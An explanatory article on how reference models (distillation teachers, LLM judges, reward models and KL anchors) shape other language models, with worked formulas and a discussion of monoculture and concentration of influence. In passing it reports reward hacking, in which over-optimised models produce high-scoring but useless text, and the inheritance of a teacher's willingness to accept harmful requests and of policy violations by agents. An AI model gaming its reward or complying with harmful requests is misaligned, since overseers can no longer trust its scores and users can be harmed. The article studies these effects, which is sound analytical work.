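# Who chooses the models that other AI models are trained to resemble

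## How one model becomes the standard for another

A reference model is an AI model that developers use as a standard when training another. The new model may learn to reproduce the reference model's text, to earn high scores from it, or to stay within a certain distance of it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely use all three methods, partly because they are cheap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of having a person judge between two answers at a dollar or more, and of having a leading model do it at under a cent.

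Whoever chooses the reference model may well choose it for a single quality, such as skill at mathematics or scores that agree with those of human raters. But the model also has other traits, including how it opens its answers, how readily it refuses requests, and what it tends to write when a user asks about abortion or immigration. Whether the new model also acquires these traits depends a good deal on the training procedure.

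### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any stretch of text h, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, p(v | h), and over the whole vocabulary these probabilities add up to 1. To generate an answer, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over the answer's tokens y₁ to yₙ:

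p(y | x) = p(y₁ | h₁) × p(y₂ | h₂) × … × p(yₙ | hₙ)

Here hₜ stands for the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer. At this level, what people call a model's style or opinions is a pattern in the probabilities it assigns to the next token given hₜ. A model leans one way on a disputed question if it assigns more total probability to answers on that side.

Pretraining sets these probabilities for the first time. The developer takes a large collection of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss:

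L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | hₜ)

Now y is a document from the collection, hₜ is the part of it before position t, Σₜ sums over all positions, and log is the natural logarithm. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of the text the document's author wrote.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and fragments of an encyclopedia's calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama model further, answers in two sentences with Bush's name and his years in office.

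That further training is called post-training. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example answers with the same loss as before, and preference tuning, which raises the probability of answers that raters prefer. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's work, for example by checking a sum or running code. This last kind of training needs only an answer key, but instruction tuning and preference tuning need good answers or judgments of answers, and most reference models are used to provide these. Some developers also use a reference model earlier, as a teacher during pretraining.

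### Teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, with guidance from another, the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) names several purposes: moving a large model's abilities into a smaller one, merging specialists into a single model, and making permanent a behaviour that at first appears only with extra context in the prompt.

The plainest form uses only text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects its answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest:

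L = − Σₜ log p(uₜ | hₜ)

Here uₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, hₜ is the prompt plus the teacher's tokens before that point, and p is the student. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the teacher wrote the text. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so the student learns both the digits of a result and the cheerful sentence before them. The developer controls what the student learns by choosing the prompts and deciding what to throw out.

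Because text is all it takes, the teacher can be a rival's model that the developer reaches only through a paid interface. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview from a company that hosts open models, calls this the black-box case. In the white-box case the developer can also read the teacher's probabilities, and the student learns from the whole distribution at each position:

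L = − Σᵥ q(v | h) log p(v | h)

The teacher's probability for token v is q(v | h), and Σᵥ sums over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "however" 0.6 and "but" 0.4, a student trained on the probabilities learns from both words and their proportion, instead of only the one word that appears in a single text. To get these probabilities, the developer normally has to run the teacher itself. Lambert adds that the two models often have to share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

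How far is the student from the teacher at any moment? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes z, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log( P(z) / Q(z) )

with the sum running over all outcomes. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. People speak of it as a distance, loosely, since swapping P and Q changes the value. Song and Zheng show that the white-box loss above equals H(q) + D(q ‖ p), where H(q) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out its predictions are. Nothing the student learns can alter H(q), so lowering the loss amounts to lowering D(q ‖ p), which is called the forward KL.

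Reversing the order gives the reverse KL, D(p ‖ q), and the order affects how much of a teacher's range survives in a student that cannot match it exactly. Suppose the teacher has two stock answers to a question, each with probability 0.49, and a third answer with probability 0.02. One student puts 0.98 on a single stock answer and 0.01 on each of the others. Another student gives all three the same probability. Forward KL is 1.58 for the concentrated student and 0.32 for the spread-out one, so it clearly favours the spread-out student. Reverse KL is 0.63 and 0.68, which slightly favours the concentrated one. Forward KL weights each outcome by the teacher's probability, so it rises sharply if the student drops one of the teacher's common answers. Reverse KL weights by the student's own probability, so answers that the student never gives add nothing to it. It becomes large when the student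 favours text that the teacher rates as nearly impossible, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that it is infinite if the student gives some probability to a token and the teacher gives it none.

Reverse KL is the standard loss in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. The method addresses a weakness of training on finished text. A student that has seen only the teacher's answers has practised only on the teacher's beginnings. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a point that no example covered, and further mistakes become more likely. On-policy distillation trains the student at exactly those points:

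L = average, over the student's answers, of Σₜ D( p(· | hₜ) ‖ q(· | hₜ) )

This time hₜ contains the student's own earlier tokens, and the dot stands for all the tokens of the vocabulary. Computing the full divergence at every position is expensive. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the 16 tokens that the student rates most probable. The most widely used version, according to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), goes further and looks at nothing but the token the student actually wrote. Its reward is

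log q(yₜ | hₜ) − log p(yₜ | hₜ)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.02, the reward is about −2.3.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how the student determines where scoring happens and the teacher supplies the target at those places. Song and Zheng point out that, in the single-token version, a token gets little direct correction if the teacher favours it but the student almost never produces it. The teacher's influence is therefore limited mostly to reordering what the student can already produce, whereas training on finished text can push the student toward sentences it would hardly ever have produced.

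A student can have several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a routing function that assigns each prompt to a teacher by subject, so a developer can use one model as the standard for code and another for conversation. A teacher does not have to be larger than its student. It can be an earlier version of the same model, a copy with extra training in one subject, or, as Hugging Face explains, the same model with a hint added to its prompt.

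### LLM judges

A judge influences training through its verdicts, and the trained model need not be trained on any of the judge's own answers. The developer gives the judge, a language model, written instructions, a question and two candidate answers. Under the instructions that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models, the judge must compare the answers impartially, disregarding their order and length, then give a short explanation, followed by a letter for the winner or for a tie. Earlier systems skipped the explanation and compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B".

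A judge model's verdict is generated text, and it depends on the same parameters that would produce the model's own answer to the question. The developer writes the judge's instructions, but the judge's training determines everything they leave open, such as how to weigh a warm tone against a missing detail.

A developer can use a judge model's verdicts to discard weak answers before instruction tuning, to label which of two answers is better, or directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a language model compares two answers using principles that people wrote beforehand. The developer therefore chooses both the principles and the judge, and the public may learn about only one of these choices.

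Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation with plenty of room for exceptions (human raters share biases too), but it matters when choosing a judge. The accidental errors of many raters partly cancel, but collecting more labels from one judge does not dilute an error it makes consistently.

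### Reward models

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and comparisons are not numbers. A reward model supplies the conversion. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference in their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

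To train the reward model, the developer collects pairs in which a person or a judge has chosen y⁺ over y⁻, and lowers the loss

L = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all pairs. When both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. With the chosen answer one unit ahead, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31, and with the chosen answer one unit behind, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A lead of one unit has a definite meaning all the same: raters should prefer that answer about 73 times in 100.

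Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and developers then train the whole model on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models as commonly starting from the same instruction-tuned model that they will later help to improve. A reward model's values can therefore, in principle, come from either the comparisons or the underlying language model.

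The score also combines accuracy, politeness, length and political slant into a single number, and later training uses only that number. If raters preferred confident answers, the model is rewarded for confidence as well as correctness, and a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell which of them raised it.

### The KL anchor

A reward model is reasonably reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Training too hard for high scores can produce text that scores well but is useless to a reader; Lambert mentions endless repetition, sudden changes of language and runs of special characters. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, typically as it stood after instruction tuning, and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it. This frozen copy is the KL anchor, which papers commonly call the reference policy or, in a narrower sense of the term, the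 reference model.

Write a(y | x) for the anchor's probability of answer y, and p(y | x) for that of the model in training. The aim is to find the p that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − (1/β) × D( p(· | x) ‖ a(· | x) )

where the average runs over answers that p generates, the dot now stands for all possible answers, and β is a positive number set by the developer. The larger β is, the more reward counts against closeness to the anchor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens the weight on the penalty to a price: the model may gain reward, but it pays for raising the probability of answers that the anchor treats as unlikely.

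This problem has an exact solution. Define a distribution b by multiplying the anchor's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

b(y | x) = a(y | x) × exp( β × r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of a(y | x) × exp( β × r(x, y) ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the expression to be maximised makes the anchor's terms cancel. What remains is

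(1/β) × ( log Z(x) − D( p(· | x) ‖ b(· | x) ) )

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals b, so b is the best model that training could produce. It is proportional to the anchor times exp(β × reward).

Papers put β in different places, so comparing settings across them requires checking the notation first. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert put it in front of the penalty, so the exponent is r/β and a larger β keeps the model closer to the anchor. A β of 3 in the formula above is therefore a β of one third in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the exponent with β to the power −1, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls its parameter γ.

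The anchor keeps training from moving a model entirely to the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The anchor gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores B one unit higher than A. With β = 1, A's weight stays at 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, so B's share is 0.27 / 1.17, or roughly 0.23. With β = 3, B's weight is 0.1 × e³, or about 2.0, and its share is roughly 0.69. If training had followed reward alone, B's share would have reached 1.

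Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-unit reward lead for B over A means that raters prefer B about 73 times in 100. Yet at β = 1 the fully trained model still gives answer A in 77 of 100 cases, because the anchor favored A. With the same reward model and β but an anchor that gives A and B equal probability, the trained model would give B in 73 of 100 cases instead of 23. If an anchor gives B zero probability, no finite reward can make the trained model produce B, because the reward only scales the anchor's probabilities.

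*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the formula as a generalised form of Bayes's rule, with the anchor as the prior belief, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and β determining how much the evidence counts. A developer can also weaken the prior's influence by repeatedly taking the trained model as the new anchor and training again. The algebra in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, if each round reaches its optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with the reward's weight multiplied by k. In the example, three rounds at β = 1 take B from 0.10 to 0.23, then 0.45, then 0.69, the same value that one round at β = 3 would give. In practice, training algorithms only approximate the exact solution, so the formula describes where training is heading but may not match where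 a particular run stops.

The anchor is hard to do without. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round to express the reward through the trained model and its anchor:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log( p(y | x) / a(y | x) ) + (1/β) × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. A developer can therefore replace r with this expression in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This removes the need for a separate reward model, but the anchor stays in the loss. When the model that wrote the compared answers is not available to serve as the anchor, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred answers, so whoever wrote those answers also shapes the anchor.

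### Where the roles meet

One outside model can influence another in several of these ways at once. For example, a developer might instruction-tune a base model on a leading model's answers, freeze the result as its KL anchor, build a reward model from the same checkpoint, and have the leading model label the comparisons. In the formula for b, the leading model would then have shaped a through its answers and r through its labels. The developer could accurately describe this work as preference tuning of its own model without mentioning the leading model.

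The people who choose these models don't always know they are making a choice. Developers like to reuse public collections of answers and comparisons, and when they do, they adopt the teacher or judge that the collection's makers selected. The anchor, the model that training keeps the new one close to, tends to follow from the choice of starting model, which people usually base on ability, size, cost or licence.

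Outsiders depend on what developers publish. The Tülu 3 recipe is fully open, including its data and training stages. Lambert writes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. A model's published parameters are of limited help because they don't identify the teacher, the judge or the value of β.

| Role | What the trained model takes over | Who usually picks the reference model | What an outsider can see of the choice |
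|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The teacher's wording, or its probabilities for each token | The student's developer, or the makers of a public collection of answers | The teacher's name, if a technical report or the published data give it; otherwise only a resemblance between the two models |
| LLM judge | The judge's ranking of other models' answers | The team that prepares the comparisons or the reward, or the makers of a public collection of comparisons | The judge and its instructions, where the developer publishes the data or the recipe; otherwise nothing directly |
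| Reward model | A single scale on which style, accuracy and opinion all count | The developer's post-training team, which trains a reward model or downloads one | The scores themselves, if the reward model is public; for a private one, at most a general description |
| KL anchor | The starting model's probabilities, as far as reward does not outweigh them | The developer, mostly as a by-product of choosing a model to start from | Often the name of the base model, if the developer gives it; less often the exact checkpoint and the value of β |

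## Theory: when shared reference models concentrate influence

When many developers train on the same reference model, one company's decisions about that model can show up in products it has nothing to do with. How much this matters depends on which of three things are present: influence, where a model's traits spread to other models; power, where a person or an organisation can steer what spreads; and legitimacy, where the people affected have a say. Each can occur without the others.

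Traits can spread between models by accident. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic inadvertently trained an initial version of Claude 4 on hallucinated text from Claude 3, and that this version then produced the same hallucinations. Anthropic owned both models but could hardly control a transfer it hadn't noticed. *Imprinting* (2026) describes a case that is even harder to notice, in which students acquired a teacher's readiness to accept harmful requests even though their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

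A company can have power over other developers' models before any of them have been trained on its model's output. If a hundred developers have agreed to use the company's next model as their judge, the company can already decide what all of them will reward. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes power over people as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs and desires, and asks how large the effects are, how much of life they cover and how many people they reach. Lazar points out that someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter but could decide an evenly split election. Similarly, a slant that is barely detectable in one student model might matter across hundreds.

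Good results alone do not make power legitimate. Lazar argues that power must also follow proper procedures and rest with people who have the authority to use it, and *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) traces that authority to democratic authorisation by the community. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri is writing about whether the public believes that power is rightful, which differs from having a say, since people sometimes accept rules they had no part in making. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), many of the leading reward models are not publicly available, so the public often cannot even inspect them.

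People can also be consulted without any effect on how models are trained. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants compared values that might guide ChatGPT's answers. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had lost. A developer could train a model on the winning values but is not obliged to.

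### A better ranking that leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* whether algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even if that algorithm is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and any given candidate is worth the same to both. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own evaluator or buys a ranking from the only vendor. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its ranking. The firms' own evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms buy its ranking, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

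Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate two competing firms' private evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever its rival does. Yet when both firms adopt it, both are worse off than if neither had. The proof relies on two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different people first, the person ranked first on either one is on average better than the person ranked second on that same ranking. Second, the firm that picks second does better when the firm that picked first used a less accurate ranking.

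In an invented example, three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the noise models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. In this model, each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for the private evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, so an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the expected value of the person a firm hires.

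| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each averages 123.6 instead of 124.1. The firm that picks first gains from the better list, rising from 142.9 to 147.2. But the firm that picks second falls from 105.4 to 100, because it has to take the next name on the list its rival has already used, rather than use an independent ranking from its own evaluator.

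The loss in this example is only about half a per cent, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) gives a limit on the loss. With any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself, provided that every ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If rankings can break that condition without restriction, the loss has no limit.

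The factor of 2 could well fail for LLM judges and reward models. It would no longer apply to a judge that always preferred the longer of two answers, because that judge would be wrong whenever the shorter one was better. The factor also doesn't measure variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who benefit both from matching an AI's norm and from staying distinctive. There is no loss as long as conformity is worth no more to them than distinctiveness. If it is worth more, they conform too much, and the loss of diversity can be arbitrarily large.

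Hiring is an imperfect comparison for model training because a candidate can take only one job, whereas a thousand developers can train on the same answer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) analyse a closer case, in which any number of people can choose the same option. Each person picks whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop trying it and never learn that it is better. When separate groups keep separate records, one group's bad luck need not mislead the others, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period the separate groups together identify the better option more often. In AI, a popular reward model might similarly underrate a way of answering that users like. Developers who all trained against that reward model would produce few such answers, so they would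 have little chance to learn that users liked them.

### Failing together

Shared reference models may also lead different systems to fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with an outcome homogenisation ratio. If k systems have failure rates f₁ to fₖ, the ratio is

(share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

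The denominator is the joint failure rate expected if the systems failed independently. Three models that each fail 10% of the time would then all fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If they all fail together in 5% of cases, the ratio is 50. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as expected, and 0 means that there are none. Inaccurate systems will often fail together by chance, so dividing by the expected rate avoids mistaking poor accuracy for similarity.

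Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems that share components fail together more often. They trained models for related tasks either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Sharing the examples generally raised the ratio but left error rates nearly identical, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. On the task of spotting earrings and necklaces in photographs, systems trained from scratch failed together more than those built on CLIP, a general image model. The CLIP systems failed together more when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and added a classifier than when they trained it further. Observers therefore learn rather little from knowing that systems share a starting model unless they also know how developers adapted it.

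A high ratio can come from differences in question difficulty rather than from anything the models share. Suppose a tenth of the questions in a test are so hard that each of three models fails 80% of them, and each model fails about 2.2% of the rest. Each model then fails 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent among questions of the same difficulty, all three fail together on 5.1% of questions. That is 51 times the 0.1% expected if their mistakes were independent across the whole test.

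Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this is a practical problem. They reanalysed 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Allowing for question difficulty greatly reduced the apparent excess agreement, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected. But this correction can also hide real similarity, because difficulty has to be estimated from the same models' mistakes. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, their method attributed shared errors to hard questions. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared only as the researchers added other developers' models. Anyone who reports that models agree "too much" has to say how much agreement would be normal, and the data alone do not determine that.

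### Counting teachers

How concentrated is influence if developers choose among several teachers? Take a hypothetical market with 100 student models, of which teacher A supplies 60, B supplies 25 and C supplies 15. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

The index is 1 when everyone uses the same teacher. Its inverse is the effective number of teachers, or the number of equally popular teachers that would produce the same index. Here that is 1 / 0.445, or about 2.2.

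Now suppose that B's developer trained it on A's answers, and that B passes on everything it took from A and nothing else. B's 25 students then belong to A as well, and the index becomes

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

This leaves about 1.3 effective teachers, although developers still see three names to choose from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) similarly credits an adapted model's Hugging Face downloads to its base model in some of its analyses. The paper considers it equally valid to credit the adapted model itself, which makes sense because the right choice depends on how much of the base model remains after adaptation.

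Full transmission from A to B is an upper bound. B's developer may have discarded some of A's answers, added data from elsewhere and trained B further, and B's students can acquire only the traits of A that remain in B. If half of B's influence comes from A, the shares are 72.5%, 12.5% and 15%, the index is 0.56 and there are about 1.8 effective teachers. The fraction transmitted probably differs from trait to trait. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher wrote toxic text in response to harmless prompts about as often as instruction-tuned models did (20.3% against 17.7%), but produced stereotypes more than twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%).

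The bound holds only for the family tree as drawn. If C also descends from A, the index reaches 1 under full transmission. Such links are easy to miss. Hong and colleagues traced the models, datasets and other materials behind 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies by hand, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. They could record only what developers had disclosed.

A high index also doesn't mean that A's developer has much power, because the index is the same whether other developers download A's weights or use A through a paid interface. A's developer can't change copies that others have already downloaded, but it can change the answers that the interface gives, which their next student models will learn from.

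### The case for a common teacher

Concentration spreads good conduct as readily as bad, and may do so with little training data. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) trained small agents on data from 768 conversations with a well-behaved teacher. In a comparison using only the teachers' actions, that teacher's students were fully safe in both test conditions, while students of a teacher with the fault mostly were not when precedents were present. If most developers used the safe teacher, they would get this benefit without each having to discover the problem. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they depend on many interacting ones.

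Hedden and Raghavan also argue that, contrary to a common claim, a shared algorithm doesn't shut more people out. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not firms share a ranking. A shared ranking can also draw on independent opinions. In their simulations, firms made the best hires with a single ranking that averaged every firm's estimates, followed by separate rankings and then an ordinary shared ranking. A developer could likewise average several judges. This is a good answer to Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, though Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such an ensemble may be impractical. Judges with a common ancestor would also add less than the same number of unrelated judges.

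Developers can also switch to another teacher model, so a company that abuses its position as a teacher's maker may soon lose the developers who use it. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B as teacher, and the full data-generation method still beat its simpler versions. Leading positions among open models have not lasted. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022 and then lost much of that share, partly to Chinese developers.

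That threat is more credible when the substitute is better. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), student models trained to write proofs about computer programs reached 39% accuracy with data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with data from the smaller o4-mini. Few developers would accept that drop to keep an unwanted opinion out of their models. Switching also doesn't change the models they have already trained.

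Developers can train those students further. As the formula for the KL anchor showed, enough reward can make a model often give an answer that the starting model rarely gave, so a developer who dislikes an inherited trait can in principle train it down. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a popular teacher controls its descendants. But later training works best on traits that somebody has noticed and can score. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that students of vision-language models inherited their teachers' biases and failure modes. A developer who tests such a student only for accuracy has no particular reason to reward changes in its other inherited traits.

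## What developers' documents say about their choice of teachers

In 2026 several leading labs mostly use copies of their own model as teachers, at least in the last stage of training. They train each copy to excel in one field, then use the copies to teach a single model. This differs from the example with teachers A, B and C, in which developers go to another company for a teacher.

### Specialists from the lab's own model

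*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's models of that name, gives a full account of the procedure. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards for that domain. It then trains the final model by on-policy distillation, with one reverse KL term for each specialist in the loss:

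L = Σᵢ wᵢ × D( p ‖ qᵢ )

where p is the student, qᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist, usually according to its importance. More than ten specialists serve as teachers. This stage replaced one in which DeepSeek had trained a single model by reinforcement learning on all domains together. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, because the cheaper method of checking only the token the student wrote gave noisy estimates and often made training unstable.

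The electronics company Xiaomi named this method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists specialist teachers for search, coding, other tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, and each prompt goes to the specialist for its domain. In *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers come from different stages of training instead of different domains. GLM-5 went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and skills from the early rounds weakened in the later ones. Its developers therefore used the final checkpoint of each earlier stage as a teacher and drew the prompts from that teacher's training set.

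The table compares five cases. For Nemotron and Qwen it relies on the overview by Hugging Face.

| Student | Teachers | Main reason for the method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists that DeepSeek trained | Combines skills without the losses common in mixed reinforcement learning or in merging parameters |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi's own specialists, and the student's earlier self | Stops one skill from declining while another improves |
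| GLM-5 | Checkpoints from its own earlier training stages | Recovers skills that later stages eroded |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, from NVIDIA | More than ten specialists, each with its own training pipeline | Gives the student feedback on every token |
| Small Qwen3 models, from Alibaba | Larger Qwen3 models | Better results than reinforcement learning for about a tenth of the computing time |

Developers were still adopting this pattern late in the year. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a model for engineering work, describes merging four specialised teachers into one student. Its developers used the forward KL, kept the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position and grouped the rest together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a more unusual teacher in Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5, a frozen snapshot of the student itself. The snapshot replaces the other teachers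 on prompts where they would push the student into unfamiliar territory, so it also keeps the student close to its earlier state.

This is evidence against the idea that every lab copies the same rival. If ten developers each released one model and used only their own checkpoints as teachers, the Herfindahl index would be 0.1, which means ten effective teachers. A flaw in one lab's specialist models would stay in that lab's products unless another developer later trained on them.

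The influence becomes more concentrated inside a lab, though. For tasks that a program cannot check, such as judging an essay, DeepSeek has the model in training grade answers against written criteria, and it trains the model's grading along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small and varied set of human annotations. But if the model has a bias that the criteria don't catch, it could affect both the answers and the grades, and there is no outside judge to disagree with them.

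The student also learns more from some specialist teachers than from others. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 89.3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before distillation and 94.1 afterwards, slightly above its teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4, less than a third of the way to the best teacher's 51.7. For general writing, which Xiaomi measured with the Arena-Hard test, the best available teacher was the student itself before distillation. Its creative-writing score nevertheless fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while its score on hard prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1. Training in mathematics and code may have changed how the model writes, though a single pair of scores is weak evidence.

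*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a developer with many specialist teachers must decide which one is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when the specialists' behaviours conflict. In practice, somebody has to assign each prompt to a teacher. A user's question about a medical statistic could reasonably go to the mathematics teacher, the general reasoning teacher or the safety teacher, and they might well answer differently.

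### Why a close relative makes a good teacher

A lab could in principle use the best model in the world as one of its teachers. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *MOPD*. Their student was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that they had first trained on example answers. They made specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from this model, and used them to teach it. They then repeated the training, replacing only the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics.

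Before distillation, the student averaged about 50% on two competition mathematics tests. It reached 58.4% with the specialist made from its own checkpoint, close to the specialist's 59.2%. With the larger and stronger teacher, it ended at 48.6%, slightly below its starting score. The researchers also tried a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most probable tokens instead of only the token the student wrote. This worked about as well as the first version with the student's own specialist, but with the larger model, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the student's accuracy fell below 1%.

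The likely explanation is that the student started training further from the larger model than from its own specialist. The reverse KL between student and teacher was initially about 0.19 per token for the larger model and 0.04 for the specialist. A student far from its teacher keeps writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the training signal mostly marks its tokens as wrong and gives very little information about which tokens would be right. In the run that declined slowly, the student's answers also became less varied.

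This experiment tested only one student and one replacement teacher. The replacement was another Qwen3 model, so sharing a developer and a generation did not make the teacher and student similar enough. Dissimilarity can't always make distillation fail, however, since Alibaba itself taught its small Qwen3 models with larger ones. The experiment does give a technical reason for using in-house teachers, unrelated to independence from rivals or worries about rivals' values. This reason applies to on-policy distillation in particular, because a student can copy finished text however little the student resembles its teacher.

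### Where outside teachers come in

Outside teachers are therefore more likely to appear in the first round of post-training, before any specialists exist. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained the student in their experiment on instruction-following answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The mathematics examples came mainly from a collection that Hugging Face built as part of an open effort to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For software engineering, they used answers from open models that they did not name.

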